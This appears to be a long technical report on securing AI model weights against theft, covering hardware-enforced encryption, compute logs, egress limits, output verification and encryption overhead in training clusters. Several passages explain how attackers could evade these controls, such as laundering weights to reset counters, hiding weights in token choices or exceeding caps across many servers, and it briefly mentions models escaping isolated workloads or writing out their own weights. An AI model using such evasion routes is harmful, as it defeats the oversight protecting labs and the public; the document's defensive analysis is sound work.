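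To apply the rule, a chip must know how much computation has gone into the data it is about to send. Its own share is not enough, because thousands of other chips have contributed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that every intermediate result should travel with a receipt for the work behind it. Petrie and Aarne later turned this into a procedure:

1. The operator restarts each accelerator, which clears its memory.
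2. The interlock gives the new session an ID and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches a log of every session that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions that it already knows, it keeps the higher count.

Adding up the log gives the total. A single running total would be simpler but would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000.

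The log for a million chips is roughly 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider small next to the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. But chips often send much smaller amounts, such as the half-megabyte transfers that Asad and Grunseid observed, and the interlocks could not attach a 30 MB log to each of those. They would probably have to send only the changes, or let some chips summarise the log for a whole group.

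The chip must also account for the history of data that arrives from outside. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, export the weights in readable form and load them again as supposed training data, which would reset the operation count to zero. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering and suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect the outside data and sign a fingerprint of it, and the chip would check incoming data against that fingerprint. Alternatively, the chip could accept only data registered months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

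A developer could also split a model into several networks, train each one below the threshold and combine them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models could partly get around their rules in this way, because it is hard to determine on a chip whether it is training a whole system or one expert. They assume that experts exchange little data, but in many current models the experts work together in every layer and exchange a great deal, so the log would connect them. The objection applies better to networks that developers train separately from the start.

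A threshold also leaves the early part of a large training run exposed to theft. If a laboratory plans a run of 10^27 operations and the threshold is 10^26, its checkpoints are readable for the first tenth of the run. A thief who copied the last readable checkpoint would have a model that had taken nearly 10^26 operations to train. The laboratory can avoid this by turning on encryption from the beginning, but encryption is then voluntary until the run reaches the threshold.

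The log works like a very coarse form of tracking, in which everything that leaves a chip carries the same count, so the gate can't use it to identify weights. The safest way to use the log would be to encrypt all of a chip's outgoing data, apart from the short list of exceptions, once the count passes the threshold. The gate then wouldn't need to identify weights, and smaller jobs could continue as before.

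## Outputs that have to leave unencrypted

A gate that encrypts outgoing data by default still needs exceptions, and the largest is the model's answers. A model is useful only if someone can read what it writes, so at least one path out of the data center has to end in plaintext. A compromised server could use that path to send out weights instead of answers. Encryption can't protect this path, so defences limit how much data it can carry or check that the data really is the model's output.

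### Encrypting an answer for the user

Chat services already encrypt answers on their way to the user. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a stricter version that companies such as Apple and Google have built into some products. The user's app checks the server's attestation and then sets up an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected environment. Only the user's device can read the answer, so neither an eavesdropper nor the company that runs the machine learns anything from it.

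Encrypting each answer with the user's key protects the answer but does little to protect the weights. Malicious code on the server could put a piece of the weights where the answer should be, and the server would encrypt it with the user's key as usual. A user working with the thief could then decrypt that piece on an ordinary laptop, where nothing enforces encryption.

The gate must therefore treat data encrypted for a user as plaintext. Any check on that data's contents must also happen inside the protected boundary, because nobody on the network outside can read it.

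### Free passage for ciphertext, a cap on the rest

Enforced encryption works well with an egress limit. Data that only approved devices can decrypt leaves at full speed, and everything else counts towards the limit. This works because readable outputs are much smaller than the encrypted traffic. A 750-word answer is about 4 KB, while a checkpoint of the 2 TB model is 500 million times larger. A cap on readable data can therefore be tight enough to obstruct a thief without slowing backups or traffic between chips.

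Petrie and colleagues propose a maximum-cluster-size rule for FlexHEG. By default, each chip communicates with other chips only at very low bandwidth, which makes it hard to use for any job that does not fit on one accelerator. An operator who needs more bandwidth can request a cluster of chips. The chips confirm with each other which of them belong to the cluster and check that their combined computing power is below a threshold. They can then exchange data quickly with each other, but traffic leaving the cluster stays slow unless only that cluster can decrypt it.

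The rule is meant to stop people from joining many small clusters into one large one, which would let them train a powerful model without following the rules for large training runs. Small clusters would be free of those other rules. A version meant to prevent theft would differ in several ways:

- **Who may receive data quickly.** The cluster rule exempts only data that returns to the same cluster. To protect weights, the exemption could include any device that the laboratory has approved for the model.
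- **How to measure the rate.** Petrie and colleagues give no figure for the low bandwidth, but suggest averaging it over several days so that operators can load data quickly at the start of a job and remove results at the end. This would be risky for weights. An average of 1 megabit per second over three days would allow a single burst of about 32 GB.
- **When to lift the limit.** The chips might drop the limit for work that a regulator has signed, such as running a model known to be safe. But a model that is safe to run can still be worth stealing, and running it is exactly when readable answers have to leave.

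### Why the cap must apply to the total

Suppose one server generates 10,000 tokens per second across all its users, and each token is 4 bytes of text. The server sends out 40 KB per second, or about 3.5 GB per day. If a thief replaced every answer with weights, stealing a 1 TB model would take about 289 days. Customers would notice the missing answers long before then, and the laboratory would probably have a better model by the time the theft was complete.

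But a large service runs many servers with the same weights, and a thief who controls 1,000 of them could take a different thousandth of the model from each. Together they send out about 3.5 TB per day, so the thief could copy the 1 TB model in about 7 hours. With 10,000 servers it would take 42 minutes. No server would exceed its normal output rate.

The cap must therefore apply to the total, which is hard for chips to enforce individually because each chip's gate can count only the data that passes through it. A laboratory could send all unencrypted traffic through one metered exit. A network cable can also serve as a crude limit. Gloria Z notes that its bandwidth restricts how much an attacker can send even if the security software fails. Alternatively, whoever approves devices for a model could give each one a share of a fixed total, so that adding servers would not raise the limit.

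A cap on total output still has to be high enough to meet customers' needs. If all 1,000 servers are busy, their genuine answers add up to more than three times the size of the model each day. The cap also has to leave room for the busiest hours, and a thief could use the spare capacity at other times without disrupting service to customers. A service that generates images or video would need a far higher cap than one that sends only text.

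An egress limit alone may therefore delay the theft of a popular model by only hours or days. Researchers have tried to improve on this by checking that the model's answers are genuine and making them smaller.

### Checking that the model wrote the answer

Simple filters can flag answers that contain long strings of numbers or very unlikely text, but they stop only careless thieves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a stronger test, based on the fact that anyone with the weights, the prompt and the server's random numbers can predict a model's answer almost completely.

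A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 70%, "grey" 20% and "clear" 10%, one common method picks "blue" when the random number is below 0.7, "grey" when it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and "clear" when it is higher. The random numbers come from a generator with a known starting value, the seed, so another machine with the same seed should pick the same tokens.

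The check has four steps:

1. The server that passes answers to users logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample from the log.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through its own trusted copy of the model and works out which token the model should have picked at each position.
4. If the answers differ too much from what the model should have written, the security team investigates.

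Checking an answer this way takes much less chip time than generating it again. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which chips typically do three to five times more efficiently than generating new text. A cryptographic proof that the model generated the answer would give a stronger guarantee, but for a model the size of Llama 2 it takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

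Two uncompromised machines do not always choose the same token, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. If the random number is 0.69999, a tiny difference in the probability of "blue" can change the choice to "grey". In the experiments, rounding could change the token at about 2% of positions. The verifier has to accept either token there, so a thief could pass on information by choosing between them.

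The researchers calculated an upper limit on the information a thief could leak through the choice of tokens, whatever method the thief used. If the verifier would accept n different tokens at some position, the choice there can convey at most log₂(n) bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and about 17 bits for 100,000. If 2% of the positions in a 1,000-token answer allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, the answer can leak about 20 bits, compared with about 17,000 if the thief could choose freely among 100,000 tokens at every position.

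Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the largest model, their score for how well a token fits the seed rated about 0.1% of honest tokens as maximally suspicious, so they also checked whether each token was among the model's most likely candidates. With both tests, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could send less than 0.5% as much information through the largest model's answers as through unchecked text. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of answers per day, a theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. For the 1,000 servers in the example above, it would take about 58 days instead of 7 hours.

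The study is less clear about its false-alarm rate, which it gives as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. Even at 0.01% of tokens, a fully checked server producing 10,000 tokens per second would cause one false alarm every second. A laboratory would therefore have to combine many scores before raising an alarm. The study leaves open whether to combine them by user, request or machine, because the best choice depends on how the thief spreads the data.

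Checking only a sample seems workable. At 1 TB of text per day and 2 KB per message, a service sends 500 million messages a day. If a thief had altered 1% of them, a random check of 0.02% of all messages would find about 1,000 altered ones. But the thief must not be able to predict or influence which messages the verifier picks.

The result also assumes that the attacker does not control the verification server or the log, though they may control everything that users send and everything that the server returns. Every answer must belong to a logged prompt, and no data may leave by another route, including through the timing of messages. Enforced encryption could help close those other routes, while the output check covers the outputs that have to leave unencrypted. The verification server holds a readable copy of the weights, so it would need the same protection as any other approved device.

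Some attacks would still get past the verifier. If the model itself writes out its weights as part of its normal operation, the answer matches and the verifier accepts it. A thief might also find prompts that leave the choice of token open more often than ordinary conversations do, and the researchers did not measure how much this would help. The largest model they tested also had far fewer than a trillion parameters.

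The verifier works from a log, so it may also detect a theft only after the data has left. A thief who doesn't mind being caught could try to take everything within hours. Output verification therefore works best against slow, hidden leaks, and a cap on total output is still necessary against fast ones.

### Compressing answers to lower the cap

An egress limit is measured in bits, so a laboratory can lower it by compressing genuine answers. Text is very predictable, which lets a language model compress it well. Weights also compress to some extent, though generally less than text, so a laboratory should account for their compressed size when setting the limit.

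*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of shrinking a model's answers. The simplest loses no information. The sender and receiver each have a copy of the same small model, which predicts each token from the text before it. A token to which this model assigns probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits to send, so a token with a probability of 50% takes about one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about ten.

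With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the predictor, answers from real chatbot conversations shrank to 18% of their original size. The researchers then trained small add-ons for topics such as computer code or fiction, and software chose one for each conversation based on the prompt. This reduced the answers to 10%, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. In the example with 1,000 servers, each token is 32 bits as ordinary text, so if the laboratory lowered its cap to match the compressed answers, stealing the 1 TB model would take about six days instead of 7 hours.

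The compression software does not have to be trustworthy, because the cap still limits how many bits can leave even if a thief takes control of the software. But the two copies of the small model have to compute exactly the same probabilities, because rounding differences that a verifier can tolerate could make the rest of a compressed message unreadable.

The researchers also asked the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compressing them. On competition mathematics problems, rewriting and compression together reduced the data to about 4% of its original size, compared with 7% for compression alone. The user then gets a shorter text, which may be fine for a calculation but less so for an explanation.

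The most extreme method works like the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the protected boundary drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model answers them with ten bits, and the small model revises its draft. In the layered design that Rinberg and colleagues suggest, the most capable model would send out only these bits and never send text to users.

An experiment on this used two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the small Haiku and the large Opus. It covered problems that Haiku had got wrong but a larger model could solve. After ten replies from Opus, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems.

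Most of this improvement did not come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it still solved 19% to 67% of the problems on the easier tests and about 7% to 36% on the harder ones. Opus also had the correct solutions when it replied, which it would not have in normal use. Ten bits are therefore a poor substitute for an answer from the large model at present, and lossless compression looks like the more practical way to lower a cap.

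### What laboratories say they do

Anthropic described its egress limits in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when it released Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary and, unlike most of its other measures, experimental. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the system would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. It also reported a more immediate benefit, which was learning what data was leaving its systems, as it had to do before it could limit the flow. In the longer term, it thought it might have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and it saw egress limits as a step towards this.

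Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights, and in October 2026 it reported that the prototype runs on its production systems. As part of this work, it began signing all token traffic inside the company, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the aim was to detect attackers who secretly modify a model to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. A similar check could also help against theft, but Anthropic has not said how much hidden data its prototype would let through.

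OpenAI has concentrated on keeping its models from reaching the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has isolated its riskier research workloads, so that an attacker or a model that breaks out of one does not automatically gain access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also monitors its most capable models for signs of data theft and other harmful actions, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running those models. These measures block some routes by which weights could leave, but they are designed mainly to contain the models' own behaviour rather than to stop a server from sending weights in place of answers.

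Neither company gives a figure for its egress limit in these documents, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to steal a model through its answers.

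## Why training across many chips makes encryption hard

Most of the data that accelerators send never has to leave the data center in readable form. During training, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange data that only other accelerators need to read. The gate can encrypt all of this traffic without determining what it contains. But the encryption has to keep up with the data center's fastest links, and every device that receives a key has to obey the same rule, as the fourth premise requires.

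### Four ways to divide the work

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than one H100 can hold, and a single chip would need decades to train it. Developers divide the work among many chips in four main ways, and large training runs usually combine several of them.

| Method | What each chip does | What it sends to other chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Trains its own copy of the model on different examples | Gradients, once per training step |
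| Tensor parallelism | Does a part of every large multiplication | Activations, several times in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Computes a few consecutive layers | Activations to the chip with the next layers, and gradients back |
| Expert parallelism | Holds some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's activations to the chosen experts, and the results back |

With data parallelism, all copies of the model have to stay identical, so before each weight update the chips add up their gradients and share the total, an exchange called an all-reduce. A variant called fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip. Each chip fetches the other slices from the others just before it needs them, so the weights themselves travel between chips throughout the run.

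Tensor parallelism usually moves the most data, because the chips must combine their partial results before the next step of the calculation can start. Developers mostly keep it within a group of chips connected by NVLink. Pipeline parallelism moves much less data. Expert parallelism produces bursts of small messages whose destinations depend on the text, so a delay on each message slows it more than a small loss of bandwidth does.

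### One training step in numbers

Suppose a laboratory trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 512 chips. Eight chips in each server share one copy of the model through tensor parallelism, so there are 64 copies. Each chip holds 17.5 GB of weights and computes 17.5 GB of 16-bit gradients. It has to combine these gradients with those of the 63 chips that hold the same part of the other copies.

The usual method is a ring all-reduce, in which each chip sends data only to the next chip in a circle. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, illustrate it with three chips:

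1. Each chip cuts its gradients into three pieces.
2. It sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After two rounds, each chip has the finished total for one piece.
3. The chips pass the finished pieces around the circle. After two more rounds, every chip has all three totals.

With n chips there are 2 × (n − 1) rounds, and in each round a chip sends 1/n of its gradients:

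data sent per chip = 2 × (n − 1)/n × size of its gradients

For 64 copies, this comes to about 35 GB per chip in every training step. A network connection that carries 50 GB per second transfers that in 0.7 seconds. If encryption limits the connection to 10 GB per second, the transfer takes 3.5 seconds.

Whether this slows training depends on how much arithmetic the chip can do during the transfer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If each copy of the model processes 16,000 tokens per step and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, each chip has about 2.1 seconds of arithmetic per step. It can send some gradients while computing others, so a 0.7-second transfer may add almost no time. A 3.5-second transfer takes longer than the arithmetic and makes the whole step at least two thirds longer.

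Tensor parallelism adds much more traffic. In a model of this size, the activations for one token are about 8,000 numbers, or 16 KB. With 80 layers and four all-reduces per layer (two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass), each chip sends about 9 MB per token, or nearly 150 GB per step. NVLink on an H100 can send that in a third of a second, but at 10 GB per second it would take 15 seconds. Encryption on these links therefore has to run at close to link speed. By comparison, a chip that passed the activations for all 16,000 tokens to the next stage of a pipeline would send about a quarter of a gigabyte.

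These volumes also make counting bytes useless for detecting theft. In each step, the gradient exchange alone sends twice as much data as the chip's share of the weights. If malicious code replaced one byte in a thousand of that exchange with weights, it would send out 35 MB per step and the chip's entire share in 500 steps, which take less than 20 minutes. An egress limit can work at the edge of the cluster, where little readable data has to leave. Between chips, protection has to come from encryption and from control over who can decrypt.

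### Why the estimated cost is misleading

Petrie and Aarne estimated that encryption at full speed would take about 3% of an H100's computing capacity for NVLink, 11% for HBM and 0.5% for PCIe. They based this on 75 operations per encrypted byte and the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

The printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB per second, which would give 11% again. The printed result of 0.5% is correct for the actual PCIe bandwidth of 128 GB per second.

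A bigger problem with the 3% estimate is that it compares encryption with a capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, nearly all of which are multiplications and additions in circuits built to multiply tables of numbers. AES swaps bytes according to a fixed table, shuffles them and combines them with XOR, which those circuits are not designed to do. An H100 that encrypted in software would have to use its general-purpose cores, which Nvidia rates at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about a thirtieth as many. Encrypting all NVLink traffic at 75 operations per byte would take 67.5 trillion operations per second, so by this measure it would occupy those cores completely. This comparison is also rough, because Nvidia's figure is for floating-point arithmetic and a 32-bit core can sometimes handle four bytes at once, but it suggests that 3% is far too low for encryption in software.

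The 3% estimate doesn't apply to encryption in dedicated circuits, which use some of the chip's space and power but none of its arithmetic capacity. Encryption in these circuits instead reduces bandwidth and adds delay, neither of which the estimate includes. Blackwell's NVLink has cryptography hardware that works at close to the full speed of the link, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

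Asad and Grunseid measured how encryption affects bandwidth and latency on B200s. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of large transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. The speed of an all-reduce on four GPUs fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of 16%, although their table gives 10%. A very short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, and this added delay matters most for expert parallelism.

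### Measured slowdowns in training

Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, studied data-parallel training before Nvidia had released drivers that encrypt traffic between GPUs. They added their own GPU encryption programs to ordinary training runs. On four GPUs, encryption made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. On eight GPUs, a step took 16 times as long on average and almost 82 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

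The main cause was the number of messages. Training software normally sends gradients in many small batches, so that it can start sending before it has computed them all. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step. In every round of each all-reduce, a chip encrypts one piece of data and decrypts another:

operations per chip = 4 × all-reduces × (n − 1) = 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704

Lee and colleagues then made the batches about ten times larger, which reduced the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and the encryption overhead by 90%. GPT-2 XL on four GPUs still took about three times as long as without protection. Arranging the GPUs in a tree instead of a ring increased the overhead, because a GPU in the middle has to decrypt data from two others before it can pass anything on. In a smaller test with fully sharded training on two GPUs, protection added only 21% to the training time.

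The largest of these slowdowns probably far exceed what current hardware would show. The researchers used software for work that Blackwell does in dedicated circuits. GPT-2 XL also processed only one text at a time on each GPU, so it did little arithmetic relative to the encryption overhead. On a single GPU, the researchers' version came within 16% of Nvidia's real confidential mode, but that comparison did not involve links between GPUs. Their explanation of how the overhead grows is more useful. As a ring gets longer, each chip sends roughly the same amount of data in more and smaller pieces, so any fixed overhead per message adds up.

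Asad and Grunseid, at the company Confidential.ai, tested Nvidia's actual encryption on a server with eight B200 chips by training the same models with confidential mode on and off.

| Model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
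| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole increase to encrypted communication between the GPUs, since the arithmetic was no slower. The GPUs also drew less power in confidential mode because they spent more time waiting.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to comply with regulation, and 20% if people at a high level strongly supported it. An increase of 11% to 13% is probably too much for a laboratory that only wants to be careful, but affordable for one that sees theft of its weights as a serious threat. For a $100 million training run, that increase would be $11 million to $13 million.

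However, all eight GPUs were in one server, and neither group measured training across several servers. That kind of training is likely to be much slower on this generation of hardware, because in confidential mode a network card cannot read a GPU's memory directly. Gradients have to travel from the GPU to its host, across the network to another host, and from there to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted connection between a GPU and its host carries about 10 GB per second. The encryption for each GPU runs on a single processor core, and using more threads did not help. With 16 threads, the speed into the GPU fell to 5.4 GB per second.

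This connection would lengthen the all-reduce in the 512-chip example from 0.7 to 3.5 seconds. If the same core also has to decrypt data the GPU sends and encrypt data the GPU receives, the all-reduce could take about 7 seconds.

The remedy is a standard called TDISP, which lets a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU or network card as a trusted device. Data can then go directly between the GPU and the network card, and encryption circuits in the link protect it. In June 2026 the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. Rubin has encryption circuits for these links, but Nvidia's description of the platform includes no measurements of a large training run with them turned on.

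### Measured slowdowns when running a model

Protection slows a model much less once it is trained. When Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, confidential mode reduced its output by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs produced 94% of the output of eight, so running this model on more GPUs mostly added traffic to encrypt.

The loss fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048. The model processes the whole prompt at once, which requires the GPUs to exchange a lot of data. After that, it generates one token at a time for each user, and the GPUs spend much of the time waiting for data from their own memory, so a slightly slower link between them makes little difference.

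The performance loss also depends on how the work is divided among the chips. With prompts of 32,000 tokens and short answers, a model using tensor parallelism lost 14.5%, while another using data and expert parallelism lost about 2%. A laboratory can therefore avoid some of the loss by changing how it spreads the model over its chips.

Some much larger losses are unrelated to links between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34% to 39% on a single GPU with standard software, because the GPU waited in each round while new tokens travelled to the host. Modified software that handled this transfer in the background nearly eliminated the loss in a test with another model. Each command to the GPU also took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, which adds up when software sends nearly 200 commands for each round of tokens. Recording the commands in advance and sending them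 as one avoids most of this delay.

In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) also tested a single GPU, an H200 running a small Llama model. Throughput was 63% lower in confidential mode when the model handled one request at a time, and 35% lower when it handled 64 at a time. These results show how much confidential computing can reduce throughput when the software is unsuitable or the workload is small, but they are weak evidence about large clusters.

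Nvidia advertises inference at "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its results for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s show losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, so 98% is near the good end of the range. These losses are fairly close to those Asad and Grunseid found for well-tuned software. Nvidia's benchmark does not cover training.

### Switches that add up gradients

Encryption also conflicts with having network switches add up the gradients, a technique that makes all-reduces faster. In a ring, each chip sends nearly twice the size of its gradients. With the switch doing the addition, each chip sends its gradients once and receives the total once. In the 512-chip example, this would reduce the data each chip sends from about 35 GB to 17.5 GB. Nvidia says its version, SHARP, cuts all-reduce traffic by up to 50% and the time that tensor-parallel calculations take by up to 20%.

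A switch must decrypt numbers to add them, so it has to be an approved device, and the fourth premise must hold for it too. It would need the same protections as an accelerator and a great deal of encryption hardware, because one tray of switches in a Rubin rack carries up to 28.8 TB per second, as much as eight GPUs can exchange over NVLink.

Checking what a switch is running is already practical. According to Nvidia, in the mode that puts eight Hopper GPUs and their switches in one protected group, attestation also covers the switches' configuration. But that mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so it is not evidence that a switch can decrypt and re-encrypt data at full speed.

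The laboratory could also stop adding gradients in the switch and accept a slower all-reduce. It could instead hide the gradients with random numbers that cancel out, which cryptographers call secure aggregation. If one chip adds 500 to its gradient and another subtracts 500 from its own, the switch can compute the correct total without receiving either original gradient. This needs exact arithmetic, but chips usually train models with rounded numbers, so adding a large random number to a tiny gradient would round the gradient away.

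Encrypted data is easier for a switch to copy than to add, because the switch can send the same ciphertext to many chips without reading it, as long as those chips all have the key. This favours Petrie and Aarne's choice of one key per sender, though that choice has a drawback if an attacker breaks into one of the chips.

### What one compromised chip can read

Suppose an attacker extracts the keys from one of the 512 chips and can also record traffic on the network. With one key per sender, the attacker can read everything sent by any chip that sends data to the compromised one. If the operator has declared that any chip may send data to any other, the compromised chip holds the keys of all 511 others, and the attacker can read the traffic of the entire cluster.

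The simplest remedy is to declare only the connections the job needs. In the example, each chip receives data from the seven others in its server and from one neighbour in the ring. The attacker would then have eight senders' keys instead of 511. However, the operator must plan the layout precisely and declare it again whenever it changes.

Separate keys for each connection would limit the damage further, and for much of the traffic they would add little work. In a ring, a chip sends its gradients to only one other chip. With expert parallelism, it sends different data to each recipient, so separate keys take up more storage but do not require more encryption. They require more encryption only when a chip sends the same data to many others, since the switch could then no longer copy one ciphertext for all of them. The laboratory could use shared keys for only this traffic.

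Neither remedy protects weights that the compromised chip is supposed to receive. In the example, each chip holds an eighth of the model, so an attacker needs to compromise a chip in each of the eight positions to obtain all of it. With fully sharded training across all 512 chips and no tensor parallelism, every chip receives every slice of the weights in each step, so one compromised chip could collect the whole 140 GB within seconds. How a laboratory divides its model affects security as well as speed. Tensor parallelism takes the most computing resources to encrypt, but it exposes less of the model to each chip.

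The risk that at least one chip is compromised grows with the number of chips. If each chip independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised, that risk is about 15% in a cluster of 16,000 chips and 63% in a cluster of 100,000. Real failures would not be independent, because a flaw in one chip usually exists in every chip of the same design. Even so, security that seems excellent for one chip can be inadequate for a large training run.

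Setting up the keys also becomes harder as the cluster grows. If all 16,000 chips had to communicate directly with one another, they would need to send about 256 million encrypted keys at the start of a job. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this public-key work could become significant in very large clusters. They suggest that a central service that approves connections could reduce the work, although the chips would then depend on that service.

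### Replacing chips during a run

The chips in a large cluster also change during training. Meta's Llama 3 training run, for example, stopped eight or nine times a day. Whenever an operator replaces a chip, the new chip needs permission to read the model.

When an Nvidia GPU resets, it loses its session keys and must agree on new ones with the host and pass attestation before it can run any program (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). In an enforced-encryption cluster, a replacement GPU would also have to be on the approved list, exchange keys with its neighbours and load its part of the latest checkpoint. Loading is fairly quick even over the encrypted connection. At 10 GB per second, filling the 80 GB memory of an H100 would take eight seconds.

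Waiting for approval could take much longer. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day run had lasted five minutes longer, the run would have lost about 39 hours, or 3% of its time. With an extra hour each time, it would have lost more than 19 days.

A laboratory can avoid the wait by approving spare chips before the run starts. If it keeps 2% of a 16,000-chip cluster in reserve, it has to buy 320 chips that mostly sit idle, and each is another device that could leak the model. The risk is smaller if a spare gets session keys only when it joins the job, because until then it can't read any of the traffic, even though it is approved.

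A chip that fails may still hold session keys, which someone could later extract and use to decrypt recorded traffic. The laboratory should remove the chip from the approved list and stop using every session key it held. If each sender uses one key for all its recipients, every chip that sent data to the failed one has to make a new key and distribute it to its other recipients, whereas with a separate key for each recipient, the cluster only has to drop the connections to the failed chip.

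Frequent failures also make tampering harder to notice. A chip that someone has unplugged looks much like one that has crashed, and a security team can hardly treat every crash as a possible break-in when there are eight a day. Automatic checks on returning and replacement chips would have to catch most tampering. Operators can also replace a tray of switches in a Rubin rack while the rack keeps running. If the switches are approved devices, the new tray must likewise pass attestation before it receives any keys.

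### Mixed hardware and distant sites

Current products form fairly small protected groups. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential computing software, every GPU in a server must be in confidential mode, and GPUs that work together must belong to the same confidential virtual machine. Blackwell servers allow at most eight GPUs per group, and a Rubin rack forms one group of 72, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. A larger training run has to connect many of these groups, and its approved list must include anything that handles readable data between them.

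The list can therefore include many more devices than the accelerators alone. If the 512 chips are H100s in servers with eight GPUs, four switches and two host processors each, the cluster contains 896 such devices, not counting network cards. The host processors are particularly important because gradients pass through their protected memory on the way to other servers.

Older chips may not be able to follow the same rule. H100s do not encrypt NVLink, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that they have to communicate through the host to keep their traffic secure. Lee and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of about 4 GB per second for encryption on the host's processor. At that speed, the tensor-parallel traffic in the example would take more than half a minute per step instead of a third of a second. A laboratory with both H100s and B200s would probably do better to leave the H100s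 off the approved list for its most valuable models and use them for other work, although those models would then have a smaller cluster.

Encryption is harder still when a cluster combines chips from different manufacturers. VentureBeat reports that AMD is building its Helios racks around open standards for the links between chips, while Nvidia uses its own NVLink. The two companies' chips would need a common protocol for exchanging keys, and each would have to accept the other's attestation. A leaked signing key from either company could then let a fake device into the cluster. Petrie and Aarne want the same guarantee processor to work with different accelerators, which would apply the same rule to all of them, but someone would have to build and test an interlock for each type.

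Laboratories may also spread a training run over several sites, and Nvidia sells network equipment for this purpose. If a laboratory divides the 64 copies of its model equally between two data centers, each site can first add up its own gradients and then send the other a total of 140 GB per step. With a step every 2.1 seconds, this requires about 530 gigabits per second in each direction. Nvidia's latest network processor, BlueField-4, can encrypt 800 gigabits per second, so the encryption itself should not be an obstacle.

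Each training step sends as much data between the sites as the model itself contains. No useful egress limit could apply to this connection, so the first site has to rely completely on the devices at the second. Each site also needs a way to approve replacement chips when the connection between the sites fails. If only the first site can approve new devices, the second may have to stop training after its next hardware fault. If both can, an intruder who takes over the approval system at either site can add a device that reads the weights.

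## Physical tampering and flaws in the protective hardware

The gate, the keys and the list of approved devices are all inside hardware that its owner can take apart. The fifth premise, that nobody can open this hardware or make it accept false information, is probably the hardest of the five to satisfy.

### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security has mostly protected users from other people, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a rule restricting what users may do makes the users themselves possible attackers. Confidential computing is already designed to protect against the company that runs the machines, but that company usually has a guarded building and a reputation to lose. Enforced encryption may also have to hold against a customer who received an encrypted model and wants a readable copy, or a laboratory that wants to escape model locking. Such owners can work in private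 for years, and they can buy more chips of the same design and ruin dozens while learning how to open one.

Besides covert and overt attackers, O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder setting, in which attackers spend little and are very afraid of discovery. A chip's setting can change without anyone touching the chip, for example if a government seizes the data center where a friendly customer was running the model.

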